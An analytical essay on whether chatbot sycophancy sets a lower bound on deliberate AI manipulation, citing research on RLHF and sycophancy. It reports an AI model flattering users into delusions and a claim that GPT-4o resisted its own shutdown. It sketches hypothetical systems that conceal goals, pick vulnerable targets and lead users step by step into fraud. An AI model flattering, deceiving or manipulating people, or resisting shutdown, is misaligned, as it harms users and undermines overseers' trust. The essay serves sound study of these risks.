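# Does accidental chatbot influence set a lower bound on deliberate AI manipulation?

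## Approval-seeking, persuasion and manipulation: what the words mean

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Developers then train the model further so that people like its answers. As a side effect, models tend to flatter users and agree with them, even when the users are wrong. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. It has changed what some people believe and do, in a few cases to the point of delusion, although nobody chose those beliefs in advance.

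Some writers on AI safety infer that if a system with no target can move people that far, one that chose its targets could surely move them at least as far. Others doubt this because people are more guarded with someone who wants something from them than with someone who agrees with them. Much of the disagreement depends on the meaning of a few words, most of which researchers use in more than one way.

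### How training on ratings teaches agreement

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) describe the basic steps in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Crowd-workers read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to predict which answer a person would pick, and scores new answers. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often. The raters' own judgement is the only check on whether an answer is true.

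That judgement leans slightly towards agreement. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic data set, had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and truthfulness also helped. They also tested the reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a polished endorsement of the user's mistake above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Newer models have replaced these, so the percentages are out of date, but the mechanism still applies.

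In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia worked that mechanism out formally. In an idealised version of the training, every possible answer becomes more or less likely according to its reward:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β stands for how hard the training pushes. Suppose, for illustration, that a model endorses a certain false claim 20% of the time, and that endorsements outscore corrections by just enough to make β times the gap equal to 1. The odds of endorsement then grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), and the rate goes from 20% to about 40%. If corrections outscore endorsements by the same amount, the rate drops to about 8%. A model that almost never endorses the claim to begin with barely moves either way, since the training has little to multiply.

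A reward model learns to favour agreeing answers over correcting ones if its raters favour them on an average that gives extra weight to lopsided verdicts. To see how often this happens, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user states a mistaken belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers then drew several answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Sharma and colleagues had also found that some forms of sycophancy grew as they optimised harder, while others shrank.

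So RLHF does not produce sycophancy in every case. For the question of deliberate influence, though, the direction of the bias matters more than its frequency. Shapira and colleagues describe a preference for whatever stance the user has signalled. The training therefore favours agreement rather than any particular opinion, and two people with opposite views on a topic can both find that the chatbot agrees with them.

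### Sycophancy and mirroring

Sycophancy is loosely defined. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects several definitions, including Ajeya Cotra's description of people who will do anything to make you happy in the short term, and supplements them with online dictionary entries. A workable definition is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

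The closing phrase is the most important part. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) similarly counts politeness, warmth, empathy and genuine agreement as sycophancy only when they reduce the quality of the information or reasoning the user gets. A chatbot that offers condolences to a grieving user is not sycophantic. A model may also repeat a user's error simply because it can't answer the question correctly. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore counts only questions that the model answers correctly when the user has expressed no view. It also separates agreement with a claim from praise of the person.

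Mirroring is the simpler act of reflecting a user's own views, mood or style back to them. It is harmless when a chatbot answers a casual question casually, but it starts to become sycophancy when accuracy suffers. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) observe in *Alignment Without Understanding* that AI sycophancy is mostly reactive. A skilled human flatterer steers the conversation towards opportunities for praise, whereas a chatbot generally responds to views the user has already revealed. The chatbot also does this in private, with no onlookers to show disapproval.

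Approval-seeking influence is the change in a user's beliefs or actions that results from sycophancy, with no particular belief or action as its target. Hearing their own views repeated back can change people, because steady confirmation can turn a hunch into a conviction and may lead a hesitant person to act.

### The quarrel over the word

In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters people to gain something. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to Athenian law, where it named people who used false accusations for personal advantage, and objects that it implies human motives. The paper suggests "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" for studies that don't measure how people perceive the answers. According to its review, no existing study measures this.

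Germani and Spitale (2026) go further in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, arguing that a model has no interests and so gains nothing by flattery. Only the humans who build and sell it can be sycophants. They would call the model "complacent", meaning that it lets the user's claims stand. They also worry that talk of a flattering machine draws attention away from the reward structures that produced the behaviour and the people who chose them. Du and colleagues agree that the system has no motives but keep the word "sycophancy", redefining it as excessive or uncritical validation.

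Germani and Spitale are right about the misplaced blame. But "complacent" suggests passivity, so it is an awkward word for effusive praise like that of OpenAI's notorious GPT-4o update of April 2025. "Sycophancy" does little harm as long as it describes a pattern in outputs without implying a motive. The lower-bound argument depends on that condition, because if sycophancy implied a motive, the influence would already be deliberate and there would be no accidental influence to compare with deliberate manipulation.

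### Persuasion, manipulation and goals

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" for any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in theory resist. It includes rational persuasion, which relies on facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Real conversations mix the two. In their example, a fitness coach cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body. Coercion is not persuasion, because a threat takes away a person's options without impairing their judgement.

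Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each has problems. Defining manipulation as hidden influence fits framing effects and subliminal messages, but it fits nagging and guilt trips poorly because they are usually obvious. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential account and then disputes it. Manipulation can be defined broadly, to cover the common ground, as influence that works by getting round a person's judgement, for example through deception, pressure or exploiting a weakness.

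Definitions of manipulation differ on whether it must be intentional, and the difference matters a good deal for machines. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) presents Robert Noggle's well-known account as requiring an agent who influences someone intentionally. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative outputs by their likely effect and their method, without reference to intention.

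*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes the problem easier to deal with by separating incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, so intent in this sense requires no inner life. The paper also reports a test by Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. For example, if a chatbot recommending a savings account picks its phrases because they get people to sign up, it should change them once they stop working, whereas sign-ups would not affect the phrasing of a chatbot that merely echoes the user's enthusiasm.

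A goal-directed system chooses what it says in order to bring about a particular outcome, whether the goal is its own or that of its operator, the business or person that deploys the chatbot. No one has a settled way to measure whether a system is goal-directed. An incentive alone does not prove that it is, because the system may never learn to act on that incentive.

### Four cases

| The chatbot | Is the influence targeted? | Who holds the goal? | Is it manipulation? |
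|---|---|---|---|
| Praises a bad business plan | No | Nobody | No, if manipulation requires intent; arguably yes, if outputs alone decide |
| Keeps conversations going, because its developer tuned it to | Yes, at staying; not at any belief | The developer, perhaps also the system | Depends on how it keeps people |
| Sells a product on an operator's instructions | Yes | The operator | Only if the pitch gets round the buyer's judgement |
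| Conceals a goal of its own | Yes | The system | Yes, on most accounts |

Sharma and colleagues asked chatbots to comment on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, and added a line in which the user claimed to like or dislike the text. The comments on the same text were more positive when the user claimed to like it and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. If the entrepreneur had said she disliked her business plan, the chatbot would probably have pointed out its flaws. Its praise is influence without a target, because nobody intended it to make her remortgage her house. Even so, the praise misrepresents the plan and is likely to strengthen her belief in it, which brings it close to manipulation as El-Sayed and colleagues define the term. But if accidental flattery counts as manipulation, it is trivially true that manipulation can achieve as much as flattery does. The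 lower-bound argument should therefore compare influence without a target to influence with one.

Tuning a chatbot for long conversations is a mixed case. Carroll and colleagues describe a parallel in video recommendation, where a system rewarded for viewing time might lead people into a long series and exploit their reluctance to quit after hours of watching. The goal is to keep people's attention, and any change in their beliefs is a by-product. Germani and Spitale would attribute the aim entirely to the developers, who exploit an agreeable model to keep customers. A chatbot manipulates people if it keeps them talking by making them feel guilty for leaving, but not if it does so by being interesting.

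Whether the sales assistant is manipulating a customer depends on what it discloses and how it tries to influence her. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes advertising that gives accurate information as less likely to manipulate, but notes that a seller can still mislead by selecting which facts to give. It also reports a long dispute over how often other advertising manipulates. In Carroll and colleagues' view, a customer is being persuaded if she knows that the chatbot is trying to influence her and meaningfully assents to it. The same pitch may not meet that standard if the chatbot poses as a neutral adviser, because she may not know that it is trying to influence her.

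Concealment sets manipulation apart. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) say that rational persuasion requires transparent goals, so a speaker who hides a goal is not persuading rationally, even if every sentence is true. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about recent, real crashes. Concealment also matters in practice, because a listener who does not know what the speaker wants may not think to resist.

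### What a system can do, what it tends to do, and "at least"

A system's capability is what it can do, while its propensity is what it tends to do. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished the two in nine studies with 10,101 participants. They gave the model a covert goal in two conditions. In one, they told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other, they did not ask for such techniques and told it not to deceive. A control group read information cards instead. The researchers counted how often manipulative techniques appeared and separately measured whether participants changed their beliefs or actions. The frequency of the techniques did not consistently predict success, so a model's propensity to manipulate may not indicate how capable it is of manipulation.

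The lower-bound argument is only about capability. Even if a sycophantic chatbot has swayed many people, this does not show that any system is inclined to manipulate, or that an operator will ask one to.

A lower bound is a value that the true quantity cannot fall below. If a runner jogs five kilometres in half an hour while chatting with a friend, her top speed is at least ten kilometres an hour. It could be eleven or twenty, but we can't tell which from the jog. The bound also applies only to comparable courses, since a runner who reaches that speed downhill may not be able to match it on the climb back.

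The question is whether the change that sycophantic chatbots already produce in people's beliefs and actions sets a lower bound on what a goal-directed system could produce on purpose. That requires a system with a target to be able to do whatever a sycophantic one does. It also requires the effect to persist when the system has to lead people to a belief they did not already hold, while they may suspect that it has a goal. If there is a lower bound, the next question is how far above it the most effective manipulation could reach.

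## The argument from accidental to deliberate influence, and what it bounds

Laid out in full, the argument for a lower bound has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Approval-seeking systems have changed what some users believe and do.
2. Nobody selected those changes. No developer, operator or system chose them as a target.
3. A goal-directed system of equal ability could say whatever an approval-seeking system says, and so bring about the same changes (the imitation step).
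4. The goal-directed system could also choose which person to influence, towards what, and when.
5. So a goal-directed system can influence people at least as much as approval-seeking systems already do.

The argument relies on the principle that extra options never lower the best result available. A chess player who may copy a computer's moves can do at least as well as the computer, because she can ignore every other move. Similarly, a system that is free to pick a target could still just flatter, so it can have at least as much influence as one that only flatters.

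The conclusion is weak, since it would be true even if the two kinds of system were equally influential. Some writers conclude more strongly that deliberate influence could go far beyond what accident has produced. That requires a further premise about headroom, the gap between the influence already observed and the most that conversation could achieve. If sycophantic chatbots already move people about as far as conversation can, the stronger conclusion is false even though the weak one is true.

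Developers trained chatbots to give answers that people like, and being liked is a good part of being persuasive. A system built to persuade people of something specific might not be much more likeable than existing chatbots. So the fact that chatbots have influenced people by accident does not by itself show that they could do far more deliberately.

### The campaign to bring back GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model behind the sycophantic update, from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users complained, and the company restored the model for paying subscribers. Users complained again when OpenAI began to pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and the model's supporters used hashtags such as #keep4o.

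Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, described these events as a model resisting its own shutdown. He wrote that other models had done so in artificial experiments, but GPT-4o had done it in real life, through users whose priorities it had changed. One commenter asked him to distinguish two hypotheses. The model might have tried to stay switched on, working towards that across many separate conversations. Or OpenAI might have tuned it to be sycophantic, and people who liked it protested when they were about to lose it. The commenter favoured the second explanation and guessed that most people did too.

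Demski largely agreed but maintained his main point, that the capability "has been demonstrated" whether the model had used it strategically or by accident. A later model that really did plot against its shutdown could use the same capability, and so could people who trained a sycophantic model as a weapon. This argument applies the imitation step to a single case.

The case of GPT-4o is harder to interpret. One participant in the discussion thought that the model had orchestrated the campaign, because its writing style seemed to turn up everywhere, and another asked for evidence. Even if GPT-4o drafted many of the posts, it needed no plan of its own, because a sycophantic model supports whatever the user wants, and these users wanted to keep it. Some of them may also have had good reasons. Another participant argued that GPT-4o was better attuned to people's feelings than its successor,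 so its defenders had lost something of real value. Customers also campaign for products that cannot persuade them, as they did in 1985, when Coca-Cola brought back its old recipe after protests against the new one. The campaign for GPT-4o is evidence of influence only to the extent that conversations with the model produced the attachment or the protest, and the discussion offered no way to separate that from ordinary loyalty.

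The campaign's aim was also unusually convenient, because a model that wanted to survive would have wanted the same thing as its users and could have achieved it just by being agreeable. The case gives no reason to think that GPT-4o could have persuaded those people to act against their own wishes, for instance by campaigning for its deletion.

In his original post, Demski guessed that recent models are less inclined to influence people in this way but probably better at it when they do. In one of the three futures he sketches, newer models do it less because they can tell when someone is watching, and they pick their targets more carefully. These guesses would need separate evidence, because the return of GPT-4o doesn't show how much stronger such influence could become.

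### Bolder and more cautious versions

The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* makes much bolder claims about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It bases its lower bound mainly on history. Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte gained control of whole countries, so the essay argues that a superintelligence could do the same by helping human proxies into power. Most people with such ambitions fail, but a machine could back many proxies at once and give more support to those who made progress. The essay also cites "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions that develop in long conversations with a chatbot, as clear evidence that existing models can already get some adults to act out of character, even to wreck their lives for just a feeling of importance. It concedes that these people are probably more mentally ill than average, but supposes that smarter models will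 affect more of the population.

The dictators are in one respect a better starting point than the chatbots, because they chose their aims and steered people towards them. But they also had parties, armies and wars. The chatbot cases involve only conversation, but nobody in them was steering people towards a chosen aim. Separately or together, the two kinds of case don't show that conversation alone can lead a targeted person to an intended outcome.

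Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are known for warning about the dangers of AI, claim much less. *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites press reports of people who became delusional without any history of mental illness, and calls them "a small amount of evidence" about how easily AIs might come to manipulate healthy people.

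Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly interested in whether AI systems do what their makers intend. A chatbot can explain well why one should not encourage a delusion and then encourage it, and its developers can spend months trying to stop this without success. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a man called John who agrees that flattering a friend on the edge of psychosis is harmful and does it anyway. Nobody should give John a great deal of power, they argue, even if all his friends were already fragile. This argument would stand even if accidental influence set no lower bound on deliberate manipulation.

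Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the models do not appear strategic. For example, when ChatGPT has a hedge fund manager under its influence, it doesn't try to get him to pay vulnerable people to talk to ChatGPT. This supports the premise that nobody selected the changes. But if the chatbots never tried to steer anyone, we can't use these cases to estimate how often an attempt would work.

### What imitation guarantees

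A little notation makes the gap easier to see. Take one user, and let S be the set of outcomes that a sycophantic system produces in her over, say, a month of conversations. An outcome here is a combination of beliefs and actions. Let M be the set of outcomes that a goal-directed system of equal ability can reach with the same user in the same time. If the goal-directed system can imitate the sycophantic one, every outcome in S is also in M:

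S ⊆ M

Now measure how far each outcome lies from where the user started. The scale doesn't matter, as long as it is the same for both sets. Since M contains everything in S, it follows that

largest change in M ≥ largest change in S

This weak conclusion is certain given the imitation step. But if a manipulator wants a particular outcome t outside S, t may or may not be in M, because S ⊆ M is compatible with both. In the extreme case, M and S are identical. The inequality still holds, but the goal-directed system can produce only the outcomes that the sycophantic one can, so it can't reach any target outside S.

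The same point holds when outcomes are uncertain, as they usually are in conversation. If a sycophantic system would bring the user to t with probability p, a system that imitates it can do so with probability at least p. For an outcome that sycophancy practically never produces, p is close to zero, so the guarantee is nearly worthless.

Consider three invented users, who all work in finance departments and can approve their firms' payments. Priya has an idea about gravity, and after weeks of encouragement she is sure that she has made a discovery in physics. Tom complains about his partner and comes away with a lasting grievance. Ruth asks the chatbot about its feelings and ends up believing that it is conscious. (Grand missions and belief in the AI's personhood are among the recurring delusions that Yudkowsky and Soares list.)

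| User | Where agreement leads | Change, out of 10 | A payment this might prompt by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Belief that she has made a discovery in physics | 8 | A patent application |
| Tom | A lasting grievance against his partner | 5 | A solicitor's fee |
| Ruth | Belief that the chatbot is conscious | 7 | A dearer subscription, to keep it available |

A manipulator wants each of them to approve a £20,000 invoice from a supplier that doesn't exist. The manipulator's system could imitate the sycophantic chatbot and change Priya by at least 8 points, Tom by at least 5 and Ruth by at least 7. These changes don't get the invoice paid, because agreeing with Priya, Tom or Ruth doesn't lead any of them to approve it.

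Approving the invoice would count as 1 or 2 points on most scales, since it takes a few seconds and leaves the person's view of the world intact. Ruth's change is larger, because she has changed her mind about what kinds of thing can be conscious. But a system that can cause an 8-point change can't necessarily cause a particular 2-point one. The scale measures only how far a person has moved, and a short move in one direction may be harder to bring about than a long one in another.

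A manipulator needs to be able to move a person to a chosen belief or action. The lower bound implies that a goal-directed system could change a person at least as much as a sycophantic one does. It implies control over the direction of that change only where the sycophantic system was already moving the person the way the manipulator wants. A crooked patent agent, for example, could learn something from Priya's case, since she might pay for a patent application anyway.

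### When any victim or any damage will do

Some manipulators would accept any of several outcomes. Suppose that a rival firm wants Priya to do her job badly and doesn't care how. A delusion about physics, a consuming grievance or a love affair with a chatbot would all work. Let T be the set of outcomes that would suit the manipulator. By imitating the sycophantic system, the manipulator would succeed at least as often as that system produces an outcome in T. T includes many of the outcomes that sycophancy produces in the sabotage case, but almost none in the fake invoice case.

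The distinction matters for the most direct study of the military and political risk, *Manipulating minds*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer ask in it whether an adversary could turn AI-induced psychosis into a weapon. They write that the leading explanation for this psychosis is a loop in which the chatbot's sycophancy and the user's vulnerabilities strengthen each other, but that evidence from actual cases is too sparse and uneven to confirm this.

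*Manipulating Minds* finds that technical, psychological, commercial and strategic constraints limit the damage in three kinds of scenario: chatbots that reinforce delusions by accident, adversaries that do it on purpose, and a badly misaligned artificial general intelligence (a system with broadly human or greater ability that pursues aims its makers did not intend). Accidental cases are likely to be few, and the people affected are unlikely to be concentrated in positions that matter for national security. The most worrying plausible harms come from targeting individuals or groups to impair their judgement or get them to do something harmful.

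Impairing an official's judgement is a broad target. Accidental cases provide some evidence about it, because they include people whose judgement a chatbot seems to have impaired. They provide much less evidence about getting the official to leak a certain document, which is a narrow target, like the invoice.

The freedom to choose a victim also helps some manipulators far more than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sycophantic chatbot has a million users and leads one in 10,000 of them, or about 100 people, into a serious delusion. If 50 of the users are officials, and they are no more vulnerable than anyone else, the chance that at least one of them becomes deluded is about 0.5%. This is roughly why RAND worries less about accidental cases than about targeted ones.

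Suppose the system is now given a goal. A fraudster who wants money from anyone at all can look for users who are already drifting towards something expensive. Users will often reveal this themselves, as Priya does when she asks the chatbot whether she should patent her theory. The fraudster can also approach people when they are lonely or have just gone through a separation. In this case premise 4 adds a lot. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* relies on the same freedom to choose targets when it remarks that a system that found adults too difficult could turn to children, as religions have.

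An adversary who needs one of the 50 officials gains much less from imitating the sycophantic chatbot, which guarantees only the same one in 10,000 chance with each of them. A system that adapted its approach to a particular official might do far better, but only through abilities that the accidental cases did not display. The same goes for the heads of the leading AI companies, whom *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* regards as the most obvious targets. The essay argues that they would be unusually easy to win over because they already expect AI to turn out well and are fond of what they have built. That may be so, but strangers who became deluded while talking to GPT-4o are poor evidence for a claim about those few people.

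### Where the direction comes from

Kaj Sotala, who has documented how easily chatbots slip into encouraging delusions, raised a more basic objection in the discussion of Demski's post. He disliked its talk of "brainwashing" and of a "safe dose" of chatbot use, which made chatbots sound like radiation, an outside force that harms anyone exposed to it for long enough. He said people once feared cults in the same way, yet cults kept only a few per cent of their recruits and attracted people mostly by offering them something of value. In his view, a chatbot overturns someone's priorities when part of that person's mind sees it as a source of something important that is missing elsewhere. In his comparison, a man who has been single for a long time falls in love and drops everything to move to another city, and the woman he loves is in a sense the cause even though she did nothing to bring the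 upheaval about.

If Sotala is right, the users' own wishes set the direction in which they changed. Priya wanted to be a physicist, Tom wanted someone to take his side, and Ruth wanted company. The chatbot removed the usual checks on these wishes, such as a bored friend or a sceptical colleague. How far Priya moved therefore reflects the strength of her wish as well as the chatbot's influence, and a manipulator with an unwelcome request would have only the chatbot's influence to work with. If the request conflicted with something she wanted, such as keeping her job, he would also have to overcome that wish.

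One participant replied that social conditioning clearly works, since in some societies nearly everyone holds the same religion. American soldiers whom communist captors had supposedly brainwashed returned to their old views once they were home, which might only show that conditioning at home was stronger. This is a fair point about societies, but it does little to support the lower-bound argument. A society surrounds people from birth with family, schools and ceremonies that all push the same way, while a chatbot is usually one window on a screen and competes with the rest of the user's life.

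A better reason to doubt Sotala's account is that the chatbot seems to supply some of the direction itself. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a press report about a mechanic who started using ChatGPT for troubleshooting and translation. It ended up telling him that he was "the spark bearer" and had brought it to life, which isn't what people usually want from a translation tool. Similar themes appear in the stories of people who have little else in common, which suggests a tendency in the models. (Journalists may pick out the strangest stories, and the mechanic may have brought up spiritual matters himself.) But even a strong tendency in the model is not control, because it pushes conversations in the same direction regardless of what anyone is trying to achieve.

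The best reply in defense of the lower-bound argument is that users start from their own wishes but don't have to end there. A goal-directed system could begin with what the user wants and lead her to its own target in small steps. It could tell Priya that her theory needs an experiment, that the experiment needs a special component which one small company can make, and that her employer might well pay for it because the discovery will be so valuable. The company then sends an invoice. Priya may feel throughout that she is pursuing her own project.

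With Ruth, the chatbot might need even fewer steps. She cares about the chatbot itself, so it could tell her that it needs the money to stay alive. Of all the accidental outcomes, devotion to the chatbot is probably the most useful to a manipulator, because a devoted user may do many different things on request. There are hints of this in the press reports. According to one that Yudkowsky and Soares include, ChatGPT persuaded a woman who had been managing her schizophrenia well that the diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop taking her medication. She followed its advice and was badly harmed. But she may have longed to hear that she was not ill, in which case the chatbot was again telling a user what she wanted to hear.

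*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) gives some support to the idea of small steps, observing that people can often fit new arguments comfortably into what they already believe. The essay describes a hypothetical busy politician whose AI system is trying to turn him against a longtime adviser. He trusts the AI because it has been right before. He once dismissed its warning about an infrastructure bill, and his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Over a month, the AI tells him that the adviser is undermining him, and a think-tank report and a flood of emails from constituents, some of them fabricated, seem to confirm it. When he asks for the case against the accusation, the AI shows him only the weakest counterarguments. The AI has been right about other surprising things, so he has no particular reason to check this claim.

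This is a fairly plausible story about control over direction, but sycophancy plays almost no part in it. The politician trusts the AI because it gives good advice, including advice he doesn't want to hear, and the essay mentions chatbot psychosis only in passing. The AI also acts outside its conversations with him, by shaping what his staff and constituents tell him. The essay assumes that nobody has taken precautions and, for most of its length, that different AI systems cooperate in the deception. Even then, it claims only that such an AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", like turning on the adviser, not that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. It describes active suspicion and the effort to verify claims as the hardest obstacle for the AI, though it expects few officials to make that effort.

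The small-steps reply also depends on several assumptions. There must be a path from the user's wish to the target on which the user would accept every step. Some targets may have no such path. Tom's grievance against his partner leads easily to a solicitor, but getting from there to a fake supplier takes ingenuity. The system must also find the path, which means judging what this particular user will accept next, and it must keep the user's trust throughout.

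A path with many steps can also be unlikely to succeed. If Priya's path has six steps and she accepts each with a probability of 90%, having accepted those before it, she reaches the invoice 53% of the time. At 70% per step, she reaches it only 12% of the time. A patient system could do better if it could retreat after a refusal and try another route, but it could do worse if each refusal made her more wary of the next suggestion.

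The manipulation could also fail if Priya talks to the wrong person along the way. In August 2025, *The New York Times* told the story of Allan Brooks, who had a delusion that one chatbot had encouraged. He escaped it partly by describing it to a second chatbot, which quickly identified the claims as baseless. The newspaper's journalists then found that they could draw the second chatbot into a similar exchange, so it had helped Brooks because it came to his story fresh, not because it was more reliable in general. A manipulator who needs six steps has to keep the user from getting a fresh opinion until all six are complete, or keep the user persuaded despite it.

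A sycophantic system has none of these problems, because it isn't steering the user toward a particular outcome. If Priya loses interest in gravity and takes up astrology, it can follow her, while a system trying to get the invoice paid has to bring her back.

### The same words from a different speaker

The imitation step itself is less secure than it looks. It says that a goal-directed system could produce the same sentences as a sycophantic one, which is hard to dispute, and infers that the sentences would have the same effect. The inference is valid if users respond only to words. If they also respond to what they believe about the speaker, the outcome depends on both:

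outcome = f(words, the user's beliefs about the speaker)

If Tom's chatbot tells him he deserves better than his partner, he may take this as the honest opinion of a neutral listener. If he knows that a firm of divorce lawyers runs the chatbot, the same sentence will probably sound like a sales pitch. The chatbot may then be unable to produce the outcome it produced before. If so, S is no longer contained in M, and even the weak conclusion fails.

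The imitation step works if a goal-directed system copies the appearance of having no goal along with the words. If Tom believes the system is neutral, and the conversation is otherwise the same, he should respond as he would to a sycophantic chatbot. So the lower bound holds for systems that can hide their goals. How hard that is depends on how easily people become suspicious and how much they then discount what they hear.

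But a system that perfectly imitates a sycophantic chatbot can only have the effects that sycophancy has. To get any other result, it has to say something a sycophantic chatbot would not have said, and from then on the accidental cases no longer guarantee that it will work. In Priya's case, this happens at the latest when the chatbot recommends a supplier. She may well follow the recommendation, but she may also wonder why a chatbot that has talked about gravity for a month is now recommending where her firm should buy its parts.

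## How far approval-seeking changes beliefs and actions

The lower bound can be no higher than the change that sycophantic chatbots cause. If Priya, who moved 8 points towards believing in her discovery, would have moved 6 points without the chatbot, then the chatbot added only 2, and the bound for her is 2. To measure influence, we have to compare what happened to people with what would have happened if they had used a different chatbot or none.

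Experiments can measure how much chatbots change beliefs, because researchers can assign people to chatbots at random. But experiments usually last minutes, and no ethics board would let researchers try to induce delusions. Records of real use contain much larger changes, but they rarely show what users would have believed without the chatbot.

### Advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models still sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

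They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a live chatbot. The researchers had made the chatbot either about as sycophantic as commercial models or not sycophantic. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

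On a seven-point scale, participants who got the sycophantic replies felt more in the right by 2.0 and 1.5 points in the two imagined quarrels and by 1.0 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by about 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively. The effects were smallest in the real quarrels, perhaps because people know far more about a quarrel they have had than about one they have just read. Still, one point is a lot for one short conversation. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 75% of those with the disapproving chatbot apologised or admitted fault, against 50% of those with the sycophantic one. The letters were the closest the experiments came to measuring behaviour. Otherwise they recorded intentions, and did not check whether participants later apologised in person.

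The experiments had no neutral chatbot because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The one-point difference is therefore between two chatbots that pushed in opposite directions. If the critical chatbot had no effect, sycophancy caused the whole difference. If the sycophantic chatbot had no effect, it only spared people a correction. That result would still be a concern for anyone worried about deliberate influence, since it would mean that a chatbot can move people away from a flattering view of themselves.

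In one of the experiments, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the reply less and thought its advice worse when it was labelled as AI, but it influenced them just as much. Neither label suggested that the adviser had an aim, so this does not show how people respond to an adviser with one. Participants who saw the adviser as more objective became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, and many described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair". Some of the influence therefore seems to depend on appearing impartial, and a goal-directed system would have to keep up that appearance to have the same effect.

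Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better and said they were about 13% more likely to come back for similar advice. Repeated conversations might add to the effect, or people might get used to the praise. An experiment with one conversation can't show which would happen.

### How true examples can mislead

A chatbot can make someone surer of a mistake, without flattering them or saying anything false, just by picking examples that fit what they already think. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how this would mislead even a perfectly logical person, then tests the effect on real people.

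Their test uses a classic puzzle. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and have to work out the rule behind them. The true rule is that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. A logical person updates their belief in each rule like this:

belief after an example ∝ belief before × probability of the example under that rule

Suppose that 10 triples fit the narrow rule and 1,000 fit the true one, and that a user thinks the two rules equally likely. The chatbot offers 8-10-12. If examples were drawn at random, this one would have a 1 in 10 chance under the narrow rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the true rule, so the user should become 99% sure of the narrow rule. But the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because the user had guessed the narrow rule, so the example is no evidence for that rule. A random example that fit the true rule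 would have refuted the narrow one 99 times out of 100.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that if a large group of such users guess each rule in proportion to how strongly they believe it, the group's average belief stays exactly where it started, even as individuals become certain. Which rule each person becomes sure of depends on what they guessed first, so the chatbot strongly affects each person's beliefs without controlling their direction.

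In the experiment, 557 people played three rounds of the puzzle with GPT-5.1, which had different instructions for each group. In each round, they rated their confidence in their guess from 0 to 100.

| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random triples of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chose triples that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
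| Chose triples that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Followed no instruction about which triples to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

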